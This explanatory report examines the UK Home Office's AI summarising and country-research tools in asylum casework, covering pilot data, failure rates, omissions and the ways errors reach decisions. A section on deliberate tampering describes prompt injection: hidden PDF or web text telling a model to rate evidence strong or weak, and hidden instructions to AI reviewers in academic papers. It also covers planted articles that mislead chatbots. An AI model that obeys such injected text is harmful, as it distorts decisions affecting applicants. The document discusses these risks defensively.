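| Dates | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
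| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average saving per case | 23 minutes (32%) on reviewing the transcript | 37 minutes on finding country information |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |

APS saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Nobody measured the two tools together, so it would be wrong to add up their savings and promise an hour per case.

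Savings of this size are plausible, but the estimates are rough. Caseworkers logged their own times, and those who had the tool knew they were testing it. The 95 ACS comparison cases came from no more than 30 people, so a few unusually slow readers could have raised the average. The Home Office warned that the units weren't representative and that it needed a larger sample to judge value for money.

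The survey figures come from even fewer people. After the first phase of the ACS pilot, 26 of the 60 caseworkers who had used the tool answered. Only six of 45 answered after the second phase, and the Home Office left out their answers. The often-repeated finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries represents six of the 26 first-phase respondents. With so few respondents, the true share among all caseworkers could easily be 10% or 40%.

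Twenty of the 26 caseworkers said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 11 said it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a news report from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported the second result as fewer than half saying the tool gave them correct information. The question was about the quantity of information, so the result doesn't measure accuracy.

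The better evidence on accuracy comes from technical specialists, the staff who check the quality of casework. They read every ACS summary before a caseworker used it and judged 9% to be inaccurate or missing information. They removed those summaries from the pilot, and caseworkers handled the cases in the usual way. If the 334 logged cases are the ones that remained, the specialists removed about 33 summaries.

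### Decision quality in the pilots

The Home Office reported that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse. Reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks, to assess a sample of decisions from each group. A similar proportion of each sample passed, and the reviewers attributed none of the failures to ACS.

This result applies only to summaries that a specialist had already approved. Caseworkers did not receive the other 9%, so the pilot could not show whether they would notice the mistakes or how a flawed summary affects a decision. The pilot tested ACS with a specialist checking its summaries, but caseworkers now mostly use ACS without that check.

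Keeping the specialist for every case would probably take more time than it saves. If the 23 minutes saved was 32% of the usual time, caseworkers without ACS spent about 72 minutes on a transcript (23 ÷ 0.32). A specialist who read the transcript just as carefully to verify the summary would spend about 72 minutes to save a colleague 23. The published saving includes only the caseworkers' time.

The sample was also too small to detect a modest harm. *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), by the independent borders inspector who monitors the Home Office, gives Calibre results for the year that included the pilots. Reviewers rated 51% of decisions satisfactory and found that 7% had probably reached the wrong outcome. If a tool raised that 7% to 9%, there would be 20 more wrong outcomes in every thousand claims. Researchers would need to review about 2,900 decisions in each group to have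 an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The ACS pilot logged 429 cases, and the reviewers looked at only some of them.

Calibre scores are not a very reliable measure in any case. When senior caseworkers assessed the specialists' own work on decisions in the year to October 2025, only 38% of the assessments were satisfactory, and some units weren't doing these second checks at all.

In interviews, the Home Office also asked 11 caseworkers whether the ACS summaries had influenced them, and none thought so. They may have been right, but a caseworker can't tell whether a summary influenced them by leaving out a fact they never saw.

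### From pilot to every caseworker

The Home Office's evaluation recommended fixing any limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards. APS reached all decision-making units by July 2025. Alex Norris, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament in a written answer that ACS became operational on 27 April 2026 (*Asylum*, Norris, 2026). In another answer, published the same day as the first, he wrote that ACS was not yet operational, but officials may have drafted that one earlier.

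A week earlier, an MP had asked about the error rates of the asylum tools, and Norris replied with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. The 23% measures the confidence of six people and is not an error rate. He gave no error rate for APS.

The borders inspector surveyed 252 caseworkers in July 2025, the month APS finished rolling out, and found that 38% had used it and 56% had used no AI tool. Use has presumably grown since, but Open Rights Group's statement that the Home Office uses both tools in every asylum decision may still be too strong.

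Excluding those who marked the question as not applicable, about half of the caseworkers in that survey agreed that the AI tools they had used gave accurate and relevant information, and 15% disagreed. On whether the tools made them more productive, 40% agreed and 28% disagreed. These answers are mostly about APS, since only six respondents had used ACS. Also, more people rated the tools than said they had used any.

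### Checks on live summaries

Most of what outsiders know about ACS since the rollout comes from Open Rights Group, which spent six months compiling ministers' letters, answers to MPs and responses to freedom of information requests, and published the results on 12 October 2026. The group identified the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the Home Office uses through Microsoft's cloud service. It also found that specialists had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

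The underlying numbers appear in a Home Office response to a freedom of information request about quality checks after deployment, which Illingworth cited in his post on 23 October. Specialists had checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed. The other 19 (9%) neither passed nor failed at first.

Those 19 were probably summaries that a specialist had flagged as doubtful. Illingworth writes that every failed or flagged summary goes to a second review, and that 30 of the 56 reviewed a second time failed again. The 45 failures and the other 19 make 64, so eight may still have been waiting for their second review. The totals alone are not enough to confirm this.

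At the first check, 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed. The second review confirmed failures in 30 of the 203 (15%). The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the campaigners as calling both rates significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. If the second reviewers were correcting the first reviewers' mistakes, 15% is the better estimate, though it could rise a little once reviewers finish the outstanding cases.

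However, the pilot's 9% was based on a different test, which counted a summary as flawed if it was inaccurate or had information missing. In live use, specialists score each summary on five criteria, but only two can fail it. A summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts in the interview. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary.

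A summary with a serious gap could therefore have counted towards the 9% in the pilot but could pass today, unless the specialist thought the gap made the whole summary useless. An accurate and complete but badly organised summary might have passed in the pilot and would fail now. The figures therefore don't show that ACS got worse after the rollout, but specialists did reject a substantial share of the summaries they checked, using a standard that is lenient about omissions.

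The 0.3% figure is less reliable. Open Rights Group based it on an estimated 70,000 cases processed by the Home Office over four months, using a monthly average of about 17,500. But ACS started on 27 April, so three months' worth, or about 53,000, would be closer. Even that looks high for interview summaries, since only about 58,500 claims were awaiting a first decision in October 2025. The monthly average may include cases at other stages or count the same case several times. If caseworkers generated 20,000 summaries, specialists would have checked about 1% of them.

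The failure rate can be reliable even though specialists checked only a small share of the summaries. If they picked the 203 at random, the failure rate at first check for all summaries is probably between about 16% and 28%, whether there were 20,000 or 70,000. If they picked mainly summaries from new users or difficult interviews, the true rate could be very different. The small share does mean that about 99 in every 100 summaries reach a caseworker without a specialist having looked at them.

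Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a failure rate of 15%, the first fifty summaries alone would have contained about seven bad ones. Illingworth reasonably treats the number of reports as evidence of how caseworkers use the inbox rather than how often summaries fail. Caseworkers can't report mistakes they don't notice, and a busy caseworker who does notice one can go back to the transcript and get on with the case without reporting it.

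APS is checked less than ACS. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it alongside the country information team. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. The Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask the tool, so an auditor could review them, but it has no plans for an independent audit.

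### What a summary leaves out

Suppose that in her UK interview Halima says the militiamen asked her brother which people he belonged to before they shot him. Later she mentions both November 2024 and January 2025. The interviewer asks why, and she explains that he died in November but the family could not bury him until January. ACS might produce this:

"Armed men in Darfur killed the claimant's brother. She gave the dates November 2024 and January 2025. She fears the fighting there."

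Every sentence in the summary is true, but it omits the militiamen's question, which suggests that they killed him because he was Zaghawa. That motive could make Halima a refugee, but without it she looks like someone fleeing a war. The summary also keeps the two dates but drops her explanation, so she seems to contradict herself, even though her answer had settled the matter.

A false statement would have been easier to catch than an omission. If the summary had placed the killing in Khartoum, the caseworker might remember that Halima came from Darfur, or could search the transcript for "Khartoum" and find nothing. With an omission, the caseworker has no word to search for. They have to read the interview, judge for themselves which parts matter, and notice that the summary leaves one out.

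Adding references to the transcript would therefore fix only part of the problem. A reference lets the caseworker confirm in seconds that a sentence is true, but it leads them only to passages the summary already covers. Developers could also mark the answers in the transcript that the summary left out, so that the caseworker reads those first. Someone would have to test whether this helps, since a long interview may contain dozens of irrelevant answers that the summary was right to omit.

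It is also hard to know in advance which details will matter. Halima might mention in passing that her uncle's shop was beside a certain market. A sensible summariser would leave that out, but the caseworker might later find a country report of a militia attack on that market in the same month, which would make the detail support her account. A person writing a summary would face the same difficulty, but a caseworker who reads the whole transcript after seeing the country report could still make the connection.

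Caseworkers who conducted the interview are best placed to notice a gap in the summary. In the inspector's survey, 73% said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, which presumably means that the same official interviews the applicant and decides the claim. The interviewer's memory offers some protection if the decision comes soon afterwards, but it fades over several months. A caseworker who inherits the file from a colleague has no memory of the interview. Inheriting files must be common, because 42% of caseworkers left in the year to spring 2025.

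### Reading everything in less time

The Home Office's main answer to these concerns is that the summary doesn't replace the transcript. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and cannot use ACS to decide it. In October 2026, a department spokesperson again said that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

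The claimed 23-minute saving makes this answer harder to accept, because it came from spending less time reviewing transcripts. Caseworkers with ACS spent roughly 49 minutes on this instead of 72. Illingworth concludes that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record.

He may be overstating it, because people read faster when they already know the outline. A 50-page transcript with 250 words per page has 12,500 words. Reading it in 72 minutes requires about 170 words a minute, and reading it in 49 minutes requires about 255, which is close to the usual speed for an adult reading silently. A caseworker could therefore read every page in 49 minutes, but would have little time to take notes or compare answers. ACS may also have replaced a second reading, since caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. Some said they saved hardly any time,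 because without references they still had to search the transcript.

The pilot's times fit both careful readers who had a head start and readers who skipped pages. The Home Office could find out which is more common by recording which pages some caseworkers open when they read transcripts. It could also create a training case in which the transcript contains a decisive fact that the summary omits, and count how many caseworkers mention that fact in their decisions.

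*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), points out that nobody requires caseworkers to compare the summary with what they read, even if they are told to read everything. EIN reported that a legal opinion of March 2026 warned of "a significant risk" that relevant facts would be overlooked if caseworkers relied on summaries. The regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted in support of the claim but, according to Illingworth, not the summary itself.

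Pressure to work quickly makes skimming more likely. The Home Office raised its productivity targets for caseworkers in July 2025, although none of its main units was meeting its quality target. In the inspector's survey, 84% of caseworkers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. If managers build the expected saving of 23 minutes into the next target, a caseworker who wants to read the full transcript slowly will have to find the time elsewhere.

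Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. Its analysis of Home Office data found that the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, while the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. These figures don't support ministers' claims that the tools speed up decisions, but they don't show that AI slowed decisions down either. The number of decisions also depends on how many caseworkers there are and how many claims are ready to decide, and the queue had already shrunk considerably by the end of 2025. A caseworker may well save 23 minutes on a transcript even if other delays make the case take longer overall.

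### What applicants and outsiders can find out

The Home Office doesn't tell applicants that it uses these tools on their claims. Turley wrote in August 2026 that applicants "are not specifically told AI has been used". When an MP asked whether people would be told, Norris replied that the department gives claimants no details of its processes or tools, and that introducing AI had not changed this.

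In his reply, he treats a summary like a caseworker's private notes, which applicants don't see either. The comparison would be fair if caseworkers always read the transcript as well. But a caseworker who takes notes has at least heard or read the answers, while a summary may be the first thing they read about a claim and may shape how they read the rest.

Halima can ask for the interview transcript and point out mistakes in it. She can't do the same with the summary, although she would be the best person to spot what it leaves out. If the refusal letter doesn't mention the militiamen's question to her brother, her lawyer can quote the transcript on appeal, but can't tell whether the caseworker read her answer and rejected it or never saw it. Showing her the summary before the decision would catch some omissions. It would also take time and often an interpreter, which the Home Office would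 have to weigh against the 23 minutes. Until applicants are shown the summary, a careful adviser could send the caseworker a one-page list of the essential facts, giving the transcript answer number for each.

Researchers have had trouble getting information too. The Home Office has refused to release the prompt that specifies what the model should include, and has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out. Neither tool is on the government's public register of algorithms, although the courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate have registered their summarising tools. The Home Office says it is completing its entries retrospectively.

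The Home Office refused a request for more information about how it had evaluated the pilots, and the Information Commissioner upheld the refusal in June 2026. The Commissioner found that the department could rely on exemptions for policy still in development and for information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The decision does not cover the quality of the evaluation.

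The borders inspector may investigate these tools further. According to Bot Mutiny, his office has asked Open Rights Group for more information as it chooses next year's inspection topics, though it would not confirm that it is considering them. An inspector could compare summaries with transcripts, which campaigners can't do without the files.

### Would a newer model do better?

The Home Office's evaluation identifies the model only as "a Large Language Model". The first ACS pilot began in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, so some of the pilot summaries may have come from a model older than GPT-4o. Developers have since released much more capable models, but no published evaluation of AI in asylum casework appears to test one on interview summaries. The 9% and the 22% are so far weak evidence of what the best current systems would get wrong.

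A newer model would probably make fewer false statements, but omissions may be harder to reduce. Any short summary of a 50-page interview has to leave out most of it, and the prompt and length limit partly determine what is left out. When Illingworth tested four chatbots on health questions in October 2026, he found that they no longer made the errors but still left information out. His test was small and on a different subject, but it suggests that replacing GPT-4o would not by itself make summaries safe to rely on.

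The Home Office has committed to publishing updated evaluations of both tools. To answer the question the pilots left open, it would have to name the model, count missing facts as failures, and study decisions by caseworkers who received unscreened summaries.

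## How do errors and corrupted inputs reach the decision?

Errors reach a decision mainly because people and software copy them from one document to the next. By the time a caseworker reads a summary of Halima's claim, an interpreter has translated her words, someone has typed them up and a model has shortened them. Officials have also checked her against a database and her account against a country report. A mistake from any of these steps looks the same in the file as a correct entry, and each document that repeats it makes it look better supported.

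Bad information reaches the decision from four sources: honest errors in recording what the applicant said, wrong or outdated database entries, country information that is outdated or invented, and deliberate tampering. All four have occurred in asylum cases, but the public examples of newer kinds of tampering appear to come from other settings.

### Small changes to an account

Changes of tone are harder to notice than mistakes such as a name translated as a month. Roshan Melwani, who has interviewed refugees for a human rights law firm, gives hypothetical examples of how a summarising model could weaken an account by changing "fled" to "left", "hid" to "stayed", or "enslaved" to "imprisoned". The last change could matter legally, because an enslaved person may be a victim of trafficking.

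He also describes a Somali client whom militiamen called "langaap", a slur that roughly means "minority". An interpreter in a hurry might say only that the men insulted him. That would be accurate, but the caseworker would lose the evidence that they attacked him because of his group.

Long interviews add another risk when a language model summarises them. *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI* (Hallmann, Borchers et al., 2026) lists a weakness called "lost in the middle", in which a language model gives less weight to the middle of a prompt than to its beginning and end. An interview may open with family and travel details and close with routine questions, which would put the account of persecution in the middle. Newer models may have less of this problem. An authority could test a model by moving one decisive answer to different places in a test transcript and comparing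 the summaries.

### Entries that follow the applicant

A wrong database entry can harm an asylum claim in more than one country. Suppose an Italian official recorded Halima as a citizen of Chad because she had travelled from there. A caseworker in a second country asks her about the entry, which she has never seen and can't explain, and refuses her claim partly because she "gave two nationalities". When a third country later reads the refusal, two authorities seem to doubt her, although all the doubt comes from the same entry.

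Entries can also go out of date. A country might record that an applicant's claim failed and not update the record after she wins her appeal. In 2024, eu-LISA counted more than a thousand Eurodac hits where late data could have made the wrong country responsible for an asylum claim.

Phone data carries a similar risk where authorities analyse it for evidence of identity or travel. Jung told Langthaler that several people may share a phone while fleeing, or someone may buy one that still holds the previous owner's data. Jung presented this as a foreseeable problem and did not describe an actual case. If Halima's second-hand phone contained photographs taken in Cairo in November 2024, they could seem to disprove her account of being in Darfur.

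### The missing Moroccan country note

In a British asylum case, both the Home Office and a tribunal judge relied on an unsupported source. A Moroccan woman had fled to the UK with her child after being forced, while still a minor, to marry a violent man with a criminal record. The Home Office refused her claim, citing a country policy note on Morocco. A first-tier tribunal judge relied on the same note in rejecting her appeal, according to the Guardian report quoted in Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum*.

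When she appealed again, a more senior judge could find no such note. The Home Office team that writes these notes could not confirm that this one had ever existed, and the judge saw signs of AI use in the first decision, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's story by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The case was ongoing in July 2026.

Nobody has publicly established which program, if any, invented the note. A person could have garbled the title of a real document. Open Rights Group had warned in January 2026 that APS could invent citations, and one caseworker in the pilot had complained of missing references, but neither account of the Moroccan case links it to APS. Neither the official who signed the refusal nor the first judge caught the faulty citation.

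Lawyers have made the same kind of mistake on behalf of applicants. In *MS (Bangladesh) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, the Upper Tribunal warned that ChatGPT and similar models can fabricate judgments with false citations. In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, Upper Tribunal judges complained that looking for cases that don't exist sends a judge "on a fool's errand". Courts in England and Wales have reported about fifty cases involving fake citations across all areas of law, according to *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

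A real source can also mislead if it is out of date. Open Rights Group notes that the Home Office is slow to update its country guidance, which APS depends on. If a militia took Halima's home town last month, APS could accurately summarise a note that still describes the town as calm. Even an up-to-date note can be used unfairly. In another Bangladeshi appeal before the Upper Tribunal, the first judge had relied on a country note published after the hearing, so neither side had a chance to comment on it.

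### How a chatbot's sentence becomes an official source

Austria's interior ministry told Adensamer and Jung that the asylum office uses general chatbots such as Perplexity and Copilot in its country research. In an answer to parliament three months before their Verfassungsblog article appeared, the minister had named only two translation programs for asylum and migration work, DeepL and the European Commission's eTranslation (Karner, 2025). He may have counted the chatbots among the ministry's unnamed projects in development or testing, but members of parliament could not have learned about them from his answer.

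Neither account documents an error in an Austrian file. The following example shows how one could get there.

1. A researcher asks a chatbot whether displaced Zaghawa have returned to a certain town in Darfur. It answers that most families had returned by spring 2026 and links to a news article. The article mentions people returning, but not Zaghawa.
2. The researcher is short of time, sees that the link works, and copies the sentence into a reply to the caseworker.
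3. The caseworker refuses Halima's claim because she could live in that town, and cites the reply as a document from the office's country information unit.
4. The unit stores the reply in its database. Another caseworker asks the office's own chatbot, which searches that database, the same question a month later. It finds the reply, quotes it correctly and gives a working link to an official document.

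The second chatbot makes no mistake. Developers often connect a model to a chosen collection of documents so that it bases its answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This makes invented answers less likely, but it can't correct a false statement in the documents.

People in the field know about this danger. *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026), by ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross's country research unit, draws on a working group of country researchers from eleven organisations. It acknowledges that researchers and the people who decide claims or advise applicants already use commercial chatbots. It also notes that a model's summary of a text people already have is easier to check than information the model has found itself. Some country research units have their own ChatGPT account, others allow only Copilot, and some ban AI tools.

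The Austrian asylum office already uses chatbots for research and is paying for this four-year project, which will produce standards for such research. Chatbot use understandably came first, since staff can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. Until the standards are ready, the office could require researchers to open every linked source and mark any sentence that a model wrote.

### Deliberate tampering

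Forged papers have long been a problem in asylum cases, and image generators now make it easier to produce a convincing scan of an arrest warrant. A scan has no paper or watermark to examine. But a fake document doesn't prove that a claim is false. Halima might buy a forged passport because she can't safely ask her government for a real one. A corrupt official can also put false information in a genuine certificate, and examining the paper won't reveal it.

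A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people, and it can let both of them use the same passport. One of two people who look fairly alike applies for a passport with the blended photograph. If the passport office accepts it, the document is genuine and face-matching software may accept either person as its holder. The US standards institute, NIST, published guidance on detecting morphs in August 2025. Programs that examine only the suspect photograph can do badly on morphs made with unfamiliar software, so a useful second check is to compare the suspect photograph with a new one taken under supervision.

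Morphed passport photos, which blend the faces of more than one person, are mainly a problem for passport offices and borders, but an asylum authority could also be misled if it relied on such a passport to establish who someone is. A morphed photo would not affect a fingerprint search. Officials also take the facial image for Eurodac themselves, so the applicant can't simply supply a morphed one.

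Planted web content can corrupt country research even if the applicant's file is untouched. A government that persecutes the Zaghawa could publish dozens of articles describing their safe return, on sites made to look like local news. A chatbot that searches the web might then present the repeated story as confirmed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of sites about a third of the time. This shows that planting can work, but the figure is a poor guide to how often it would affect ordinary country research, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to spread and included leading questions. The risk is probably highest for places that few independent journalists can reach, because there may be no other reporting to contradict the planted articles.

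A prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its intended instructions. Hallmann and colleagues list it among the risks for country research. A language model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, and developers have no fully reliable way to make it treat the document only as material to read. An applicant's adviser could add a line of white text to a PDF instructing the model to describe the evidence as strong. A hostile government could hide the opposite instruction on a web page, and a caseworker looking at the page would see nothing unusual.

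In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found academic papers containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give positive reviews. ACS is harder to manipulate this way because it summarises a transcript that officials produce, and an applicant would have to dictate the instruction in front of the interviewer. Tools that read uploaded files or search the web are more exposed. An authority can reduce the risk by extracting all the text from a file, including hidden text, and showing it to a person before a model processes it.

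### Ten facts and two steps

Even low error rates add up when a claim depends on several facts. Suppose Halima's claim depends on ten, including her ethnic group, the date of the killing and what the militiamen asked her brother. Each fact has a 98% chance of surviving translation and a 97% chance of surviving summarising. These rates are invented, and both are quite good. The chance that all ten reach the caseworker intact is:

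(0.98 × 0.97)^10 ≈ 0.60

In about four cases out of ten, the caseworker would read a summary with at least one decisive fact missing or wrong.

Checking against the source helps, but only with errors introduced after that source. The table assumes that each check catches and corrects 80% of the errors it could find.

| Check | Each fact survives translation | Each fact survives summarising | All ten survive |
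|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 97% | 60% |
| Summary against the written transcript | 98% | 99.4% | 77% |
| The same, plus translation against the recording | 99.6% | 99.4% | 90% |

Even a perfect check against the transcript would raise the result to only 82%, because the transcript contains the translation errors. Someone who understands Halima's language has to listen to the recording to catch them.

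The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a poor phone line or an unfamiliar dialect can corrupt several facts in one interview. If each applicant lost either all ten facts or none, about 95% of cases would have no lost facts. The average loss would still be about one fact for every two applicants, but it would be concentrated among a few of them. The real share of cases with no lost facts is probably between 60% and 95%.

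The checks may not be independent. A tired caseworker who misses one omission is likely to miss the next, and a second run of the same model may overlook the same facts as the first. But not every lost fact changes the outcome. If the summary leaves out the killing of Halima's brother but keeps a threat militiamen made against her, she may still get protection.

### One interpreter's mistake and one model's

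Suppose people in Halima's region use a nickname for a militia, and an interpreter translates it as "bandits". Someone who fears bandits sounds like a victim of ordinary crime. If the nickname comes up in ten of the interpreter's interviews that year, the mistake ends up in ten files, whereas a translation model that makes the same mistake in 1,000 interviews across the country puts it in 1,000 files.

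A shared model may make no more mistakes than a hundred interpreters, but it repeats the same ones across files. Interpreters make different mistakes, so sooner or later one of them will translate the nickname correctly, and a caseworker who sees both versions has a reason to ask about it. If one model translates every file, a caseworker who compares Halima's account with others from her town may take "bandits" as well supported, although all 1,000 translations come from the same model.

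The errors may also fall mostly on one group. Open Rights Group points out that nobody outside the Home Office knows how the flawed ACS summaries in the pilot were spread across nationalities and languages, so the rate for some of them could be much higher than the 9% average.

A model can produce different summaries of the same interview. Illingworth reconstructed a prompt for summarising asylum interviews, answered the questions himself and ran the summary a hundred times to show how it changed. Halima's summary might therefore omit a fact that her sister's summary of the same events includes. Developers can lower a setting called temperature so that the model more consistently picks the most probable next token. But a model that tends to invent a certain citation will then invent it every time, and ACCORD warns that lowering the temperature makes the output more consistent without making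 it more accurate.

A repeated mistake is easier to fix once someone finds it. The authority can search its files for the nickname, correct the translation and reopen the refusals. It can't do this for a hundred interpreters' separate slips. To find the affected files, it has to know which version of which model produced each text. Open Rights Group reports that Microsoft regularly updates and replaces the models on the platform that ACS uses. A summary made in June may therefore have different faults from one made in April.

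Caseworkers relied on shared sources before AI. ACCORD reports that in some countries, they mainly use reports from the national country unit, or have to use only those. A false sentence in one of those reports can affect every applicant from the country it covers.

### Checking the record

Audio recordings are the best protection against translation errors, but only if someone listens to them. Reviewing a three-hour interview with a second interpreter would be too expensive for every case, but reviewing the two minutes around each of ten decisive facts would take twenty minutes. Authorities could start with the facts they intend to use against the applicant. The transcript needs time codes to make this practical.

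Reading the record back to applicants can catch mistakes that only they would recognise, such as a wrong village. It works less well when the interpreter or program that made the mistake also translates the read-back. It is also slow, since a 12,500-word transcript takes about 80 minutes to read aloud at an ordinary pace. Reading back only the key facts would be quicker, but applicants would need a chance to add any that the official left out.

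None of this corrects a summary that a model writes later. Johari (2026) argues in *Deferring Accountability, Not Obligation* that an appeal offers little protection against an error in a summary if neither the applicant nor her lawyer knows the summary exists. Under the legal opinion that EIN describes, applicants would have access to AI-generated material.

Links from each summary sentence to the transcript would let a caseworker confirm a statement quickly, but wouldn't show what the summary left out. The links may also be wrong. Melwani cites a pilot study in which a model analysed psychiatric interviews with North Korean defectors. The model labelled symptoms of trauma fairly accurately but did poorly at matching them to the right parts of the transcript. It dates from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An authority should still test the links separately from the summaries, because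 a reference may lead a caseworker to trust a sentence more, even if they never open it.

For country information, the most useful safeguard is a record of where each statement came from. According to Mondaq, the Upper Tribunal now requires lawyers who file certain claims to certify that every legal authority they cite exists, can be found using the citation, and supports the point it is cited for. The same test would work for country sources in refusal letters. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* describes the country information in its notes as publicly accessible, so a few minutes of searching should have raised doubts about the Moroccan note.

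The invented Austrian reply would still pass the test, because it exists, has a working link and supports the refusal. A caseworker would also have to ask where the country unit got its information. Each statement should therefore carry a link to the original source, the date of the events it describes, and a label if a model found, translated or wrote it. Keeping a copy of the web page would protect against later changes.

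Tracing an applicant's own papers takes more care. An official can ask who obtained an arrest warrant, when and how, and can examine the original if there is one. But sending a copy to the court named on it could reveal the applicant's location to the persecuting government.

A wrong database entry may already have reached other documents by the time it is corrected. If Italy changes Halima's nationality from Chadian to Sudanese, the refusal that cited the old entry stays as it was. The authority needs to know which decisions relied on the entry so that it can review them. It also needs to trace decisions that relied on a withdrawn country report or a faulty model. ACCORD notes that the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require automatic logs to be kept for at least six months. An asylum appeal can easily take longer, so authorities should keep the logs at least until the applicant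 can no longer appeal.

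## Why do experts doubt that a system should decide claims on its own?

Experts doubt this mainly because nobody has a reliable record of which past applicants were really in danger. Without one, developers can train a system to predict what officials would decide, but they can't show that its decisions would be right. Experts also argue that a system can't question an applicant properly, and that a person must be accountable for a wrong refusal. Many of these objections apply to human officials too, and supporters of automation base their case on how differently those officials decide similar claims.

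### How much human decisions vary

In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) analysed US asylum decisions from first interviews up to the federal appeal courts, including 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Offices assign cases to officers at random, so officers in the same building should see a similar mix of applicants from each country.

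Asylum grant rates varied widely between officers and between judges. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. In the Miami immigration court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. Success also varied with the quality of the applicant's lawyer and the judge's gender and previous jobs.

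The Miami figures imply many mistakes. If those two judges each heard 100 similar cases, one would grant 5 and the other 88. Suppose 40 people in each group deserved asylum. The first judge would have wrongly refused at least 35 of them, and the second would have wrongly granted at least 48 claims, for a total of at least 83 errors in 200 cases. That minimum would be no lower if we assumed a number other than 40.

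This calculation assumes that the judges had similar caseloads. TRAC (2025), a research centre at Syracuse University that publishes figures on each US immigration judge, warns that judges' denial rates also depend on how many of their applicants are in detention or have a lawyer. But the gaps between judges have lasted. TRAC found that the widest gap over the six years to August 2025 was in San Francisco, where the most generous judge granted 97.1% of claims.

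Recognition rates, the share of decisions that grant protection, also differ between European countries. Between September and November 2025, the rate for Afghans was 71% in France, 81% in Germany and 94% in Greece, according to the EUAA. In another EUAA comparison, the rate for Somalis ranged from around 20–30% in some countries to over 90% in others, and the rate for Iraqis from below 10% to around 50–60%. Sudanese applicants like Halima were among the groups whose rates varied most in EUAA data for early 2026.

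These differences are weaker evidence of inconsistency than the American ones, because nobody assigns applicants to countries at random. The EUAA notes that two countries may receive people of the same nationality with different backgrounds, and that national case law differs. Still, the agency's stated aim is for an application to get the same decision wherever the person lodges it, and Europe is far from achieving this.

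A system could apply one standard to every file. It would not become harsher at the end of a long day, and it could compare thousands of cases and detect patterns that no caseworker would see. Even sceptics accept part of this argument. Amoroso (2024) writes in *Intelligent Borders* that such systems could help to remove unconscious bias, although he opposes relying on them to judge credibility.

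Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues instead responded to their results by recommending better training and more independent appeals, and did not propose quotas for officials. The immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic responses to the study, according to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. A system trained on both Miami judges' decisions would probably learn a standard somewhere between theirs. It would treat two Colombians with identical claims alike, which would be a real improvement, but it would have learned that standard partly from a judge who was badly wrong, and possibly from two.

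### What the prediction studies predict

Researchers have built programs that predict asylum decisions, mostly to study bias or help lawyers. Kinchin (2024) reviewed them in *The Human in the Feedback Loop* and found no authority using one to decide claims. In the best-known study, Chen and Eagel used more than 500,000 US decisions from a 32-year period to build a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each sort cases through a series of questions. The program used facts about the case, such as nationality and family size, and about the judge, such as gender and military service, as well as the weather and the news. It predicted 82% of decisions correctly.

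That percentage has a narrow meaning:

accuracy = predictions that match the official decision ÷ all predictions

A program's accuracy has to be compared with what it could score without learning anything. US immigration judges granted about 40% of claims between 2000 and 2004, according to Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando*, so a program that refused everyone would have been about 60% accurate. In June 2026 the judges denied 94% of claims, according to TRAC figures in the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026). The same program would have been 94% accurate that month, even though it would have refused every person the judges protected.

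In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and Chen tried to predict a case's outcome at the time it opened. According to Kinchin, they used only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. The most predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearing sessions before deciding, which suggested that some were making snap judgments. The program had no information about what had happened to the applicant, so its accurate predictions were a reason to worry about the judges.

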